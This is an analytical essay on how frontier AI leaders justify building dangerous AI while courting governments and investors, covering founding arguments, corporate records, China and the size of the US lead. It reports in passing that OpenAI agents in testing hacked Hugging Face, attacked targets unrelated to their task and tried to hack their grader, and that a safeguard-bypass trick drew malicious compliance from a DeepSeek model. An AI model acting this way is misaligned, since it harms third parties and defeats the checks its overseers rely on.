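# How the leaders of frontier AI companies reason about safety, government and commerce

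## The people, the companies and the record of what they say

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Few companies can afford to do this, and nearly all of them are in the United States and China. A small number of people decide what the largest ones do. Several of those people have said for years that the technology carries catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death, loss of human control or comparable harm. They continue to build and sell it, and they ask governments both to support the industry and to restrain it. Whether these positions are consistent depends on the arguments the leaders give and on how far to trust them, since they profit when others believe them.

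### The companies and their leaders

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He trained in physics and biology, worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and left in 2020 with the colleagues who became Anthropic's co-founders. His sister Daniela, one of the seven co-founders, is its president. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026, but public shareholders do not control the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the co-founders own holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects a majority of the directors. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's stock at the offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*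 (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, citing the company's filing, reports that most of the revenue comes from customers who pay based on how much they use the models.

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI and runs it. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the commercial company and held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, 2026). Microsoft owns 24% of the company. The newsletter Big Technology observed in 2025 that OpenAI depends more than Anthropic does on its own applications, above all ChatGPT. Much of OpenAI's income comes from subscriptions, and in early 2026 it began showing advertisements to people on the free and cheapest plans.

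Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. On 5 August 2026 he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He also still leads the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to the staff messages from Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so DeepMind, unlike Anthropic or OpenAI, does not have to support itself with revenue from its models.

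Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which now includes his AI company, xAI, renamed SpaceXAI. SpaceX went public in June 2026 in an offering that concentrated power with Musk, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* noted. Satellite internet has been its largest business. Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta, runs it and controls most of its votes. Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising.

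Satya Nadella is chief executive of Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder. Mustafa Suleyman heads its AI division. He founded DeepMind with Hassabis, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Microsoft's cloud-computing service, Azure, brought in about 36% of its revenue in the quarter to September 2026. Payments from OpenAI made up almost 11% of total revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). These percentages partly overlap, because OpenAI rents Azure's machines.

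As that last figure suggests, these rival companies are also each other's investors, suppliers and customers, which is easy to miss when their leaders talk about one another. Anthropic has large computing contracts with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and SpaceX, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. In October 2026 Suleyman told Microsoft's staff that their own base model was now stronger than the one underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as reported in Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. Microsoft owned about a quarter of OpenAI at the time. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot mostly lack these ties, and their leaders explain themselves in public far less often.

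### Why safety, government and commerce pull apart

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei on whether AI coding tools really make programmers faster. Amodei replied that Anthropic could not risk fooling itself about that. "We're under an incredible amount of commercial pressure," he said. He added that the company's safety work makes the pressure worse, and that he thinks Anthropic does more of it than its competitors. The pressure arises because each new model costs far more to train than the one before, and the money comes from customers and investors who want a model about as good as the best on the market. Safety work includes testing for dangerous abilities and alignment, the effort to get an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. This work takes staff, computing power and weeks of time, during which the unreleased model earns nothing while a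 rival is already selling.

Governments also influence these leaders, since the same government may be both a regulator and a large customer. A leader who asks for strict rules is asking for rules on his own products. One who turns down a military use can lose the contract and official goodwill, a risk that Anthropic took in its dispute with the Pentagon. Agreeing to military work can lead employees to quit. Several Google employees said publicly that they had resigned over the company's April 2026 deal with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

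Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, treated Amodei's remark to Patel as an admission that the company struggles to balance safety with profit. Amodei made the remark in passing while arguing for something else, which is one sign that it was an honest admission. But it also flatters him, because it portrays Anthropic as doing more safety work than anyone else despite great pressure.

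### What each kind of record is worth

The leaders' reasoning survives in seven kinds of record, and each one has its own audience and its own penalty for falsehood.

| Record | Main audience | What a false statement costs | What the speaker gains if the audience believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Officials, journalists, possible recruits | Embarrassment, if conduct later contradicts the essay | Influence on policy and a name for candour |
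| Interviews | The public, customers, investors | Embarrassment, sometimes on the spot | Attention and sympathy |
| Leaked memos and staff talks | Employees | The trust of people well placed to check | Loyalty and effort |
| Sworn testimony | Judges, juries, legislators | Prosecution for perjury | A won case or a friendlier law |
| Safety frameworks | Regulators, business customers, staff | Reputation, and in California a fine | Customers' trust and an argument against stricter rules |
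| Corporate charters | Directors, shareholders, courts | Lawsuits, if directors ignore the terms | Room to put a mission ahead of profit |
| Prospectuses | Investors and the securities regulator | Legal liability for material misstatements | Investors' money |

Essays are useful because they set out premises at length, and a reader can test a premise without trusting the author. The threat of a lawsuit does little to keep an author honest about his own motives. The head of a listed company does risk a suit if he misleads investors on a material fact, but a sentence about his hopes for humanity is rarely material. Interviews contain less argument, but they let someone push back, and they record unscripted remarks.

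Leaked memos seem to be the best evidence of what leaders think, but they call for some caution. Amodei told Patel that he speaks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks and writes often in an internal chat channel, where he can drop the "defensive communication" that public life requires. But he said this in public, where it also advertises Anthropic as an honest place to work. The company had about 2,500 employees at the time, and anyone who addresses that many people knows that his words may leak. The leaker also chooses which memo the public sees. Leaders badly need to keep their staff, so a memo may be blunt about rivals and still rosy about the company. Some messages to staff are effectively press releases, such as Pichai's and Hassabis's August notes, which Google published on its own blog.

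Sworn testimony carries the heaviest personal penalty for lying, which can include prison. In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyers also often hold emails that would expose a lie. Musk's suit against OpenAI and Altman has made depositions public, along with private messages that would otherwise have stayed in company files. But witnesses forget things and answer only what the lawyers ask, and the lawyers choose their questions to win the case.

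A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Because the policy is specific, outsiders can compare it with what the company did, which they can seldom do with an essay. But the company writes the policy itself and can change it. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

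Charters are harder to change, and their demands are vaguer. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Almost any decision could be justified by that phrase, so the informative parts of a charter are the ones that allocate votes.

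A prospectus, which a company files with the US securities regulator on Form S-1 before it sells shares to the public, is the strictest of the company documents, though the regulator does not vouch for its accuracy. A company can be held liable for leaving out a danger but hardly ever for exaggerating one, since a printed warning helps its defence if the danger comes about. Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages, by Mint's count. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) picked out the warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". Because companies have this incentive to over-warn, the passage is weaker evidence of what the founders believe than its legal setting suggests, and their essays are better evidence.

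Companies are also under pressure to say less about danger in a prospectus. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as it could, and so played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The two readings are compatible, because lawyers want the warning included while bankers want it kept short. A prospectus is most trustworthy on matters that a court could check, such as who holds the votes, what the company owes and where its revenue comes from.

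### Cheap and costly statements

A statement is stronger evidence of what the speaker wants if making it means giving up money, time or power.

Suleyman gave a clear example of a statement that commits the speaker to little. He wrote that if consciousness started to emerge in training, he would call for everyone to stop AI development until developers could design it out, according to Business Today's *‘Stop AI development if….”: Microsoft AI chief warns against machines gaining consciousness*. He may well mean it, but he said in the same post that he had seen no evidence of consciousness in AI. Even if it did emerge, he promised only to call for a general halt, and did not say that Microsoft would stop alone.

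One costly act was Anthropic's decision to cut off access to its models in China. Amodei told Bloomberg's Emily Chang (2026), in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that it cost several hundred million dollars, then a significant fraction of revenue. The figure is his own. The decision also fits the hard line on China that he urges on Washington, so the loss is good evidence that he will give up revenue for some other aim, but weaker evidence of what that aim was.

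A company can also earn back what it spends on safety. In the same interview, Amodei said that business customers care a great deal about trust. If he is right, a visible sacrifice for safety is partly marketing and costs the company less than it appears to. He seems aware of this problem. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025, he cited Anthropic's early spending on interpretability, the study of models' inner workings to find out why they behave as they do, as proof of commitment, arguing that the research had no commercial value when the company began it.

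Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed slower development on a single day in September 2026. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, the call was another bid for regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the firms they should restrain. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported both the endorsements and the dare. Sacks is a partisan in this dispute, but his test is fair, because promising to slow down is easier than doing it.

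### 2026 in outline

- February: Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. It also fell out with the Pentagon over two red lines, uses of its models that it refuses to allow whoever the customer is: mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.
- April: Google agreed to let the US military use its AI. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's skill at finding security flaws in software.
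- June: Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on the 1st. SpaceX went public and raised $75 billion.
- 5 August: Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind.
- September: Altman said that progress on safety would set the pace of releases from then on. OpenAI agents had earlier gone rogue during testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* recounts.
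- 12 September: Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another.
- 26 October: Anthropic made its prospectus public.
- 19 November: Anthropic's shares began trading after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Amodei promised that day to take as long over training and release as safety required, whatever the business or political pressure, in a message that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes.

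## Why build a technology one calls dangerous

Altman, Musk and Amodei each helped to found a company to build a technology that he considered dangerous, and they defend that decision with much the same argument. Someone will build powerful AI in any case, they reason, so careful people had better be among the builders. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not we take part.
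2. How it turns out depends on who builds it.
3. We would build it more safely than whoever would otherwise take our place.
4. Our joining does not speed up or worsen the contest enough to cancel that gain.

If all four are true, a person who fears AI does more good by building it than by staying out, but this conclusion does not follow if any one of them is false.

### How the founders put it

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and said the project would support all regulation. Musk replied two hours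 later that it was probably worth a conversation. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles messages released through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts.

Altman did not explain in his email what was wrong with Google, but Musk gave his own view in a July 2023 talk, of which Readwise hosts a rough transcript. He recalled long conversations about AI safety with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. According to Musk, Page did not take the subject seriously and called him a "speciesist" for siding with humanity. Google had bought DeepMind, employed perhaps three-quarters of the world's AI talent by Musk's estimate, and was controlled by a few people with special voting shares. Musk wanted a counterweight. In February 2016 he had written to a colleague that a DeepMind victory would be bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world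 philosophy". He feared mainly that a few people would control an AI that worked. Altman's remedy, in June 2015, was to build general AI first and use it for "individual empowerment".

Musk later applied the same reasoning to OpenAI. In March 2023 he signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in July he launched xAI. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as smart as a human, was going to happen, and that one could be a spectator with little influence over the outcome or a participant who could create a "hopefully better" alternative to Google DeepMind or OpenAI and Microsoft, in the wording of CMSWire's *Elon Musk launches xAI to solve the universes biggest mysteries*. Fortune (2023) reported from the same event that he also did not want to be sidelined in the race.

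Amodei's version of the argument does not single out one bad actor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls a "haunting question" about whether to work in the field at all. People talked as if building AI were a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He came to think that builders and governments could change the odds, and that a company which built carefully and got its rivals to do the same could leave the world at less risk than if the company had never existed. This is the most exact form of the argument's conclusion, because it compares the world with the company to the world without it, rather than just comparing two companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published two months earlier, describes the alternatives more bluntly. It says that not building the technology forgoes its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian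 powers", and that building it too fast is reckless.

Hassabis had less need of the argument when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, because it had no dominant rival to displace. He still has to explain why he kept up with the pace that later competition set. DeepMind frightened Altman and Musk into starting OpenAI, but Hassabis told the Guardian in 2025 that, if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and done more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

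### Whether someone would build it anyway

In his 2015 email, Altman guessed that his project could recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field. Hiring that much of a field's best talent affects whether and when the field succeeds. If Google really had most of the rest, the development that was supposed to happen "anyway" depended largely on Google and Altman's project, which had not yet been founded. Google might well have reached powerful AI alone, but nobody knows how many years later.

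The premise that the technology is coming regardless is far stronger now. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei counted three to five American companies and one in China able to make frontier or near-frontier models. With that many builders, the others would continue if one company withdrew. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are among those builders, and their founders helped make the premise true by acting on it. Each new company gave the next founder better grounds for making the same prediction.

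Amodei himself makes this kind of objection to pessimists in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *On The Adolescence of Technology* and complains that Amodei still takes it as settled that others will go ahead with building the technology. The complaint has force, because if forecasts of disaster can help cause it by making people give up, forecasts of an unstoppable race can help cause the race in the same way. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that money steers new technologies and that regulation changes where the money is, so "nothing about the AI future is inevitable".

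It is also unclear how much Amodei relies on the premise that someone will build the technology anyway. In November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Only infeasibility supports that premise. Someone who thinks a pause undesirable, even one that everybody joined, would want to build AI with or without rivals. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if it included all the relevant parties, and presumes he would say no. If Mowshowitz is right, the behaviour of rivals is not Amodei's main reason for building, and his case depends more on the benefits he expects, such as cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, and on his belief that AI can be made safe.

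### Whether the builder makes a difference

Amodei explains how a company building AI could change the likelihood of harm. Safeguards and testing affect whether a criminal can use a model to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Whether people keep control of a model depends on how carefully the company trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes that with the right choices, the risks can become "very small".

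This is mostly right for the models of 2026. Mowshowitz grants that in practice safeguards take care of most of their problems, apart from the economic and social ones. The dispute is over systems much more capable than people. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does not believe that anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. On that view, a careful company and a careless one might both lose control of such a system, so it would matter much less which of them built it first. The premise is therefore solid for misuse and for present-day models, but for loss of control over later models it depends on a diligent company being able to solve alignment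 in the time it has.

Who builds the technology matters in another way if the worry is power, as it was for Altman and Musk in 2015. Altman still worried about it in September 2026, when he named loss of control and the concentration of power in one person or company as the two major risks, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). But no company can settle this worry by vouching for itself. Amodei admitted as much in January, writing that after authoritarian governments "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His reasons, which all apply to Anthropic, were that these companies control large data centres, know best how to use the models and can influence huge numbers of users.

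### Whether they would build it more safely

Altman wanted OpenAI, rather than Google, to build AI, Musk hoped that xAI would be better than both, and Amodei left OpenAI to build AI more carefully elsewhere. They cannot all be running the safest company. Founders also have to claim that their companies will be safer before those companies have done anything. The claim therefore rests on a theory about what safety requires, and two of the founders' theories look weak.

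OpenAI's theory was that broad access to AI would keep anyone from dominating. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wrote in a draft answer for *Wired* in March 2016 that many AI agents of about equal capability could keep a bad one in check. The founders had already discussed the theory's main flaw in January, three weeks after OpenAI's launch. A correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers had warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might raise the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk's entire reply was "Yup".

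xAI's theory was that the safest AI is one that is maximally curious and seeks the truth, because a superintelligence would find a universe with humanity in it more interesting than one without. Musk also argued that if developers program a morality into an AI, someone can invert it, whereas no one can invert physics. But an AI could find people interesting without leaving them free or well. Scientists find laboratory mice interesting. The theory gives a reason why such an AI might keep some humans alive, and says little about how they would live or who would be in charge.

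How the companies have acted since then is better evidence than theory. OpenAI began as the safer alternative to Google, yet it has had the worst single incident so far. Amodei writes that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. The incident cannot prove that Google alone would have done better, and he says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

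Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on the initial training of models there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a statement reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). He said they were racing to self-improving superintelligence. This is one researcher's judgement, though he gave up his job when he published it. It does not quite contradict the premise of Amodei's case, which requires only that Anthropic be more careful than its rivals. But a company can meet that standard and still be reckless, so the public may reasonably want more.

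Anthropic's benefit to safety is hard to assess because the company should be compared with whatever would have taken its place. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, some of them might have made OpenAI safer. Anthropic's benefit would then be the extra care it takes minus the care OpenAI lost, which would be smaller than a simple ranking of the two companies suggests.

Amodei answers doubters by saying that he believes safe AI is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also says it has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the November essay of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or of why he expects to notice in time if it cannot. The sacrifices show some willingness to put caution ahead of commercial advantage, but they do not show that the company would recognise when to stop.

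### What a new rival costs everyone

The remaining premise, about the harm done by joining, is the one that founders discuss least. A small invented example shows how much depends on it. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a company stays out. If it joins, it has a 30% chance of leading the field, and when it leads the risk falls to 6%. Otherwise the risk stays at 10%. The expected risk is then

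0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.8%,

so joining gains 1.2 percentage points. But a new competitor also makes the others hurry. If the hurry adds more than 1.2 points to everyone's risk, the company should have stayed out.

More generally, joining helps only if

p × (r − s) > d,

where p is the entrant's chance of leading, r is the risk without it, s is the risk when it leads, and d is what its entry adds to the risk whoever leads. Founders supply their own estimates of p and s, and people who start companies tend to be optimistic about both. If this company would in fact cut the risk only to 9%, the gain shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.3.

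Adding another careful company to the example makes the arithmetic worse. Say the original entrant's arrival added 1 point, so that the total risk stands at 9.8%, slightly better than 10%. The newcomer is just as careful, has the same 30% chance of leading and adds another point. It takes half of its 30% from the careful company already there. Careful companies now lead 45% of the time, and the total is

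0.45 × 6% + 0.55 × 10% + 2 points = 10.2%.

The world is now worse off than if neither had joined. The newcomer could easily miss this. If it thought its predecessor was no more careful than the rest, it would calculate a gain of 1.2 points and a loss of 1. Musk had about that low an opinion of OpenAI in 2023, when he called it "voracious for profit".

OpenAI's founding emails give some idea of how a new company makes others hurry. In November 2015 Brockman hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the talk towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". On launch day in December, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to the whole team, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding salary by $100,000. By February, about ten weeks after the launch,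 OpenAI saw itself in a contest. Musk wanted a significant result within six to nine months to prove that OpenAI was for real, and warned that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind". More researchers working to tighter deadlines probably bring dangerous AI closer, even if higher pay alone does not.

OpenAI's founders later resented the same treatment from Musk. In 2024 they wrote that he had told them they would fail, "started a competitor, and then sued us", according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024).

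One reply is that competition is itself a safeguard. Musk said at the xAI launch that competition "makes companies honest" and that nobody should want one company to dominate. Kyle Kosic, an engineer who had come to xAI from OpenAI's GPT-4 project, said there that the biggest danger of AI was that a couple of entities would monopolise it. That is a serious answer if the main risk is concentrated power, but if the main risk is an accident, more competitors mean more pressure to skip tests. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on rivalry with China, says that a neck-and-neck race would press companies to release models faster and without prudent safety measures. The paper is about American and Chinese companies, but the same pressure should exist between two American ones, such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

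Amodei concedes more than the others. He writes that his plan works better if Anthropic leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says the company has tried for six years to manage this tension, with many mistakes, and that its record validates the strategy. He would also count a benefit that the example leaves out, because he thinks Anthropic improves its rivals' practices. In a footnote he says that this influence is weaker when Anthropic is behind but still works. Mowshowitz takes that as a reason not to lead, because if much of the good is available from second place, the extra acceleration from being first is harder to justify.

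Amodei's September essay suggests another defence, that speed did little harm in the early years because nobody could have used the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Studying alignment on them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about laboratory research, which does need capable models, but a weaker one about other work that takes time. Legislatures and diplomats could have used those years, and Amodei himself lists public deliberation among the things a slower pace would now make possible.

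Nobody has measured how much any of these foundings sped up the field. Amodei cites his company's record in response, rather than an estimate. In the invented example, the whole case depends on whether d is above or below 1.2 points, so a founder who cannot estimate d even roughly is betting that it is small.

### When the other builder is China

Leaders who talk to governments often cite a rival country instead of a rival company. They argue that China will build powerful AI anyway and that an authoritarian state would use it worse than a democracy, so American companies must stay ahead. Amodei wrote in January that "AI-enabled authoritarianism" terrified him. He said China had an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state, was second only to the United States in AI, and was the country most likely to overtake it.

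Amodei's main remedy is export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones for much less money, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei argued in an essay that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". Soon afterward he told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had been tracking the company for more than a year.

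In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic presents the choice as two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies have time to set the rules. In the other, the gaps remain, and Chinese models are only a few months behind, sell widely because they are cheap, and serve a more dangerous military and police. Anthropic argues that dictators have always needed human enforcers and that AI could remove the need. It also notes that the Communist Party would have had first use of the Mythos model's ability to find security flaws if a Chinese developer, rather than Anthropic, had built it first.

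Some of the paper's evidence concerns how carefully Chinese companies work, which matters even to readers who don't care which country leads. Only 3 of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. US government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when they used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often release their models for anyone to download, which lets users remove the safeguards. These are good reasons to think that Chinese models are easier to misuse, but they are weaker evidence about which country would keep control of a much more capable system.

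Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and allies also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those factors. Another essay, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, argues that authoritarianism is internal to a country and does not make it a threat to others. That argument is easier to answer than Bauschard's questions, since Anthropic's paper also cites Chinese hacking of foreign governments and exports of surveillance technology.

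By Anthropic's own account, Chinese companies stay close to American ones partly through distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, and by using American models in their own research. If so, an American company that hurries to stay ahead of China also helps Chinese companies advance, and one that slowed down would slow them to some extent.

Donald Trump has used the rivalry to argue against Amodei's call for a slowdown. On 14 September 2026, two days after the essay, he posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* reports that he also said the US already had ample criminal and regulatory power over the companies. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman replied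 indirectly by holding out the prospect of a Nobel Peace Prize.

Trump's slogan is a cruder form of what the companies had been telling Washington. A president who has heard for years that the right country must lead can easily conclude that any restraint helps its rival. Anthropic had anticipated this problem. It wrote in its May paper that the word "race" falsely suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. But it also called 2026 the likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, and that phrase may have left a stronger impression than the caveat. The government's position was not fixed, though, and by November Amodei was applauding the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents.

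In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, public policy professional Aditya Sinha applies a model of AI races developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has two players and four quantities: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Depending on these, both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. Sinha thinks Amodei's essay assumes a sprinting laggard. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, and cutting its supply of chips does not change that view. Trump's slogan implies the largest possible advantage for the winner, which leaves the least room for a deal. The model omits a great deal, including the time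 that chip controls might gain, but it suggests that persuading Beijing of the danger would be worth some effort.

At the xAI launch, Musk said he had told senior Chinese officials that a digital superintelligence could end up in charge of China in place of the Communist Party. He thought the argument had resonated and that China would regulate AI. He is the only source for the conversation, but he was disputing a claim that other leaders often treat as obvious, that China will not regulate AI.

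In September 2026 China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-backed *Global Times* gathered responses from three researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, observed that Amodei accepts that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while he campaigns to widen the American lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, said that a company which describes its product as deciding national security is no longer an ordinary company but "strategic infrastructure". Although it appeared in a state-backed paper, Xiang's observation is accurate, and Sinha makes the same one from India. A Chinese official could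 also make Amodei's whole argument with the names of the countries swapped.

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, gave different reasons in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves. He said that the company's goal was AGI, that China had to stop following others and contribute original work, and that DeepSeek would keep its models open. He also said that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. He spoke as an engineer with national pride and did not claim to be protecting the world from a worse developer. His words support Amodei on two points, because they show that a capable developer meant to continue regardless and they confirm that the chip controls hurt. They give little support to the idea that DeepSeek builds AI to strengthen the Party, though a Chinese company may have little choice about whom it serves.

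### How much delay the lead could pay for

If China is the reason not to stop, the American lead limits how long American companies can slow down. Amodei accepts this limit. As Kumari summarises his view, a slowdown longer than the lead would let Chinese projects move ahead and create a significant national security risk.

Estimates of the lead mostly compare the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are largely Chinese, with the best closed models on public sale. The engineer Sebastian Raschka scores both on a fixed index. On 3 December 2026 China's Kimi K3.1 Pro stood at 337, a score that an American model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier, according to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* In September the nonprofit Mozilla put the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight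 AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports. In October the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. The results depend a good deal on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

The measured lead is somewhere between three and ten months. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The lead of 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's hopeful scenario would allow for that, but the present lead is too short. He believes that chip controls and better security could widen it over three to five years. That may be too slow, because he also fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet.

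Amodei has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Lifland has modelled what would happen if every American company did so from January 2027. In the median estimates, which have wide uncertainty, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would come three and a half to five months later. The two-month delay would use up about two-thirds of the lead on Raschka's figure, and about a third on Epoch's.

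The usable lead may be longer than these comparisons suggest. American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. China is also short of computing power. In November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of the country's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A country that reaches an earlier frontier partly by copying may also find it much harder to advance the current one. Mowshowitz makes roughly this point when he says the lead is larger than Amodei allows if the fear is that China would go on to advance the frontier a lot. But Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private, so their open models may be weaker than the best they have. Mozilla also calculated that open models were improving faster, with the length of task they can handle doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for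 closed models.

Being a few months behind the frontier is not much of a handicap for some dangerous uses. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model anyone can download, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates.

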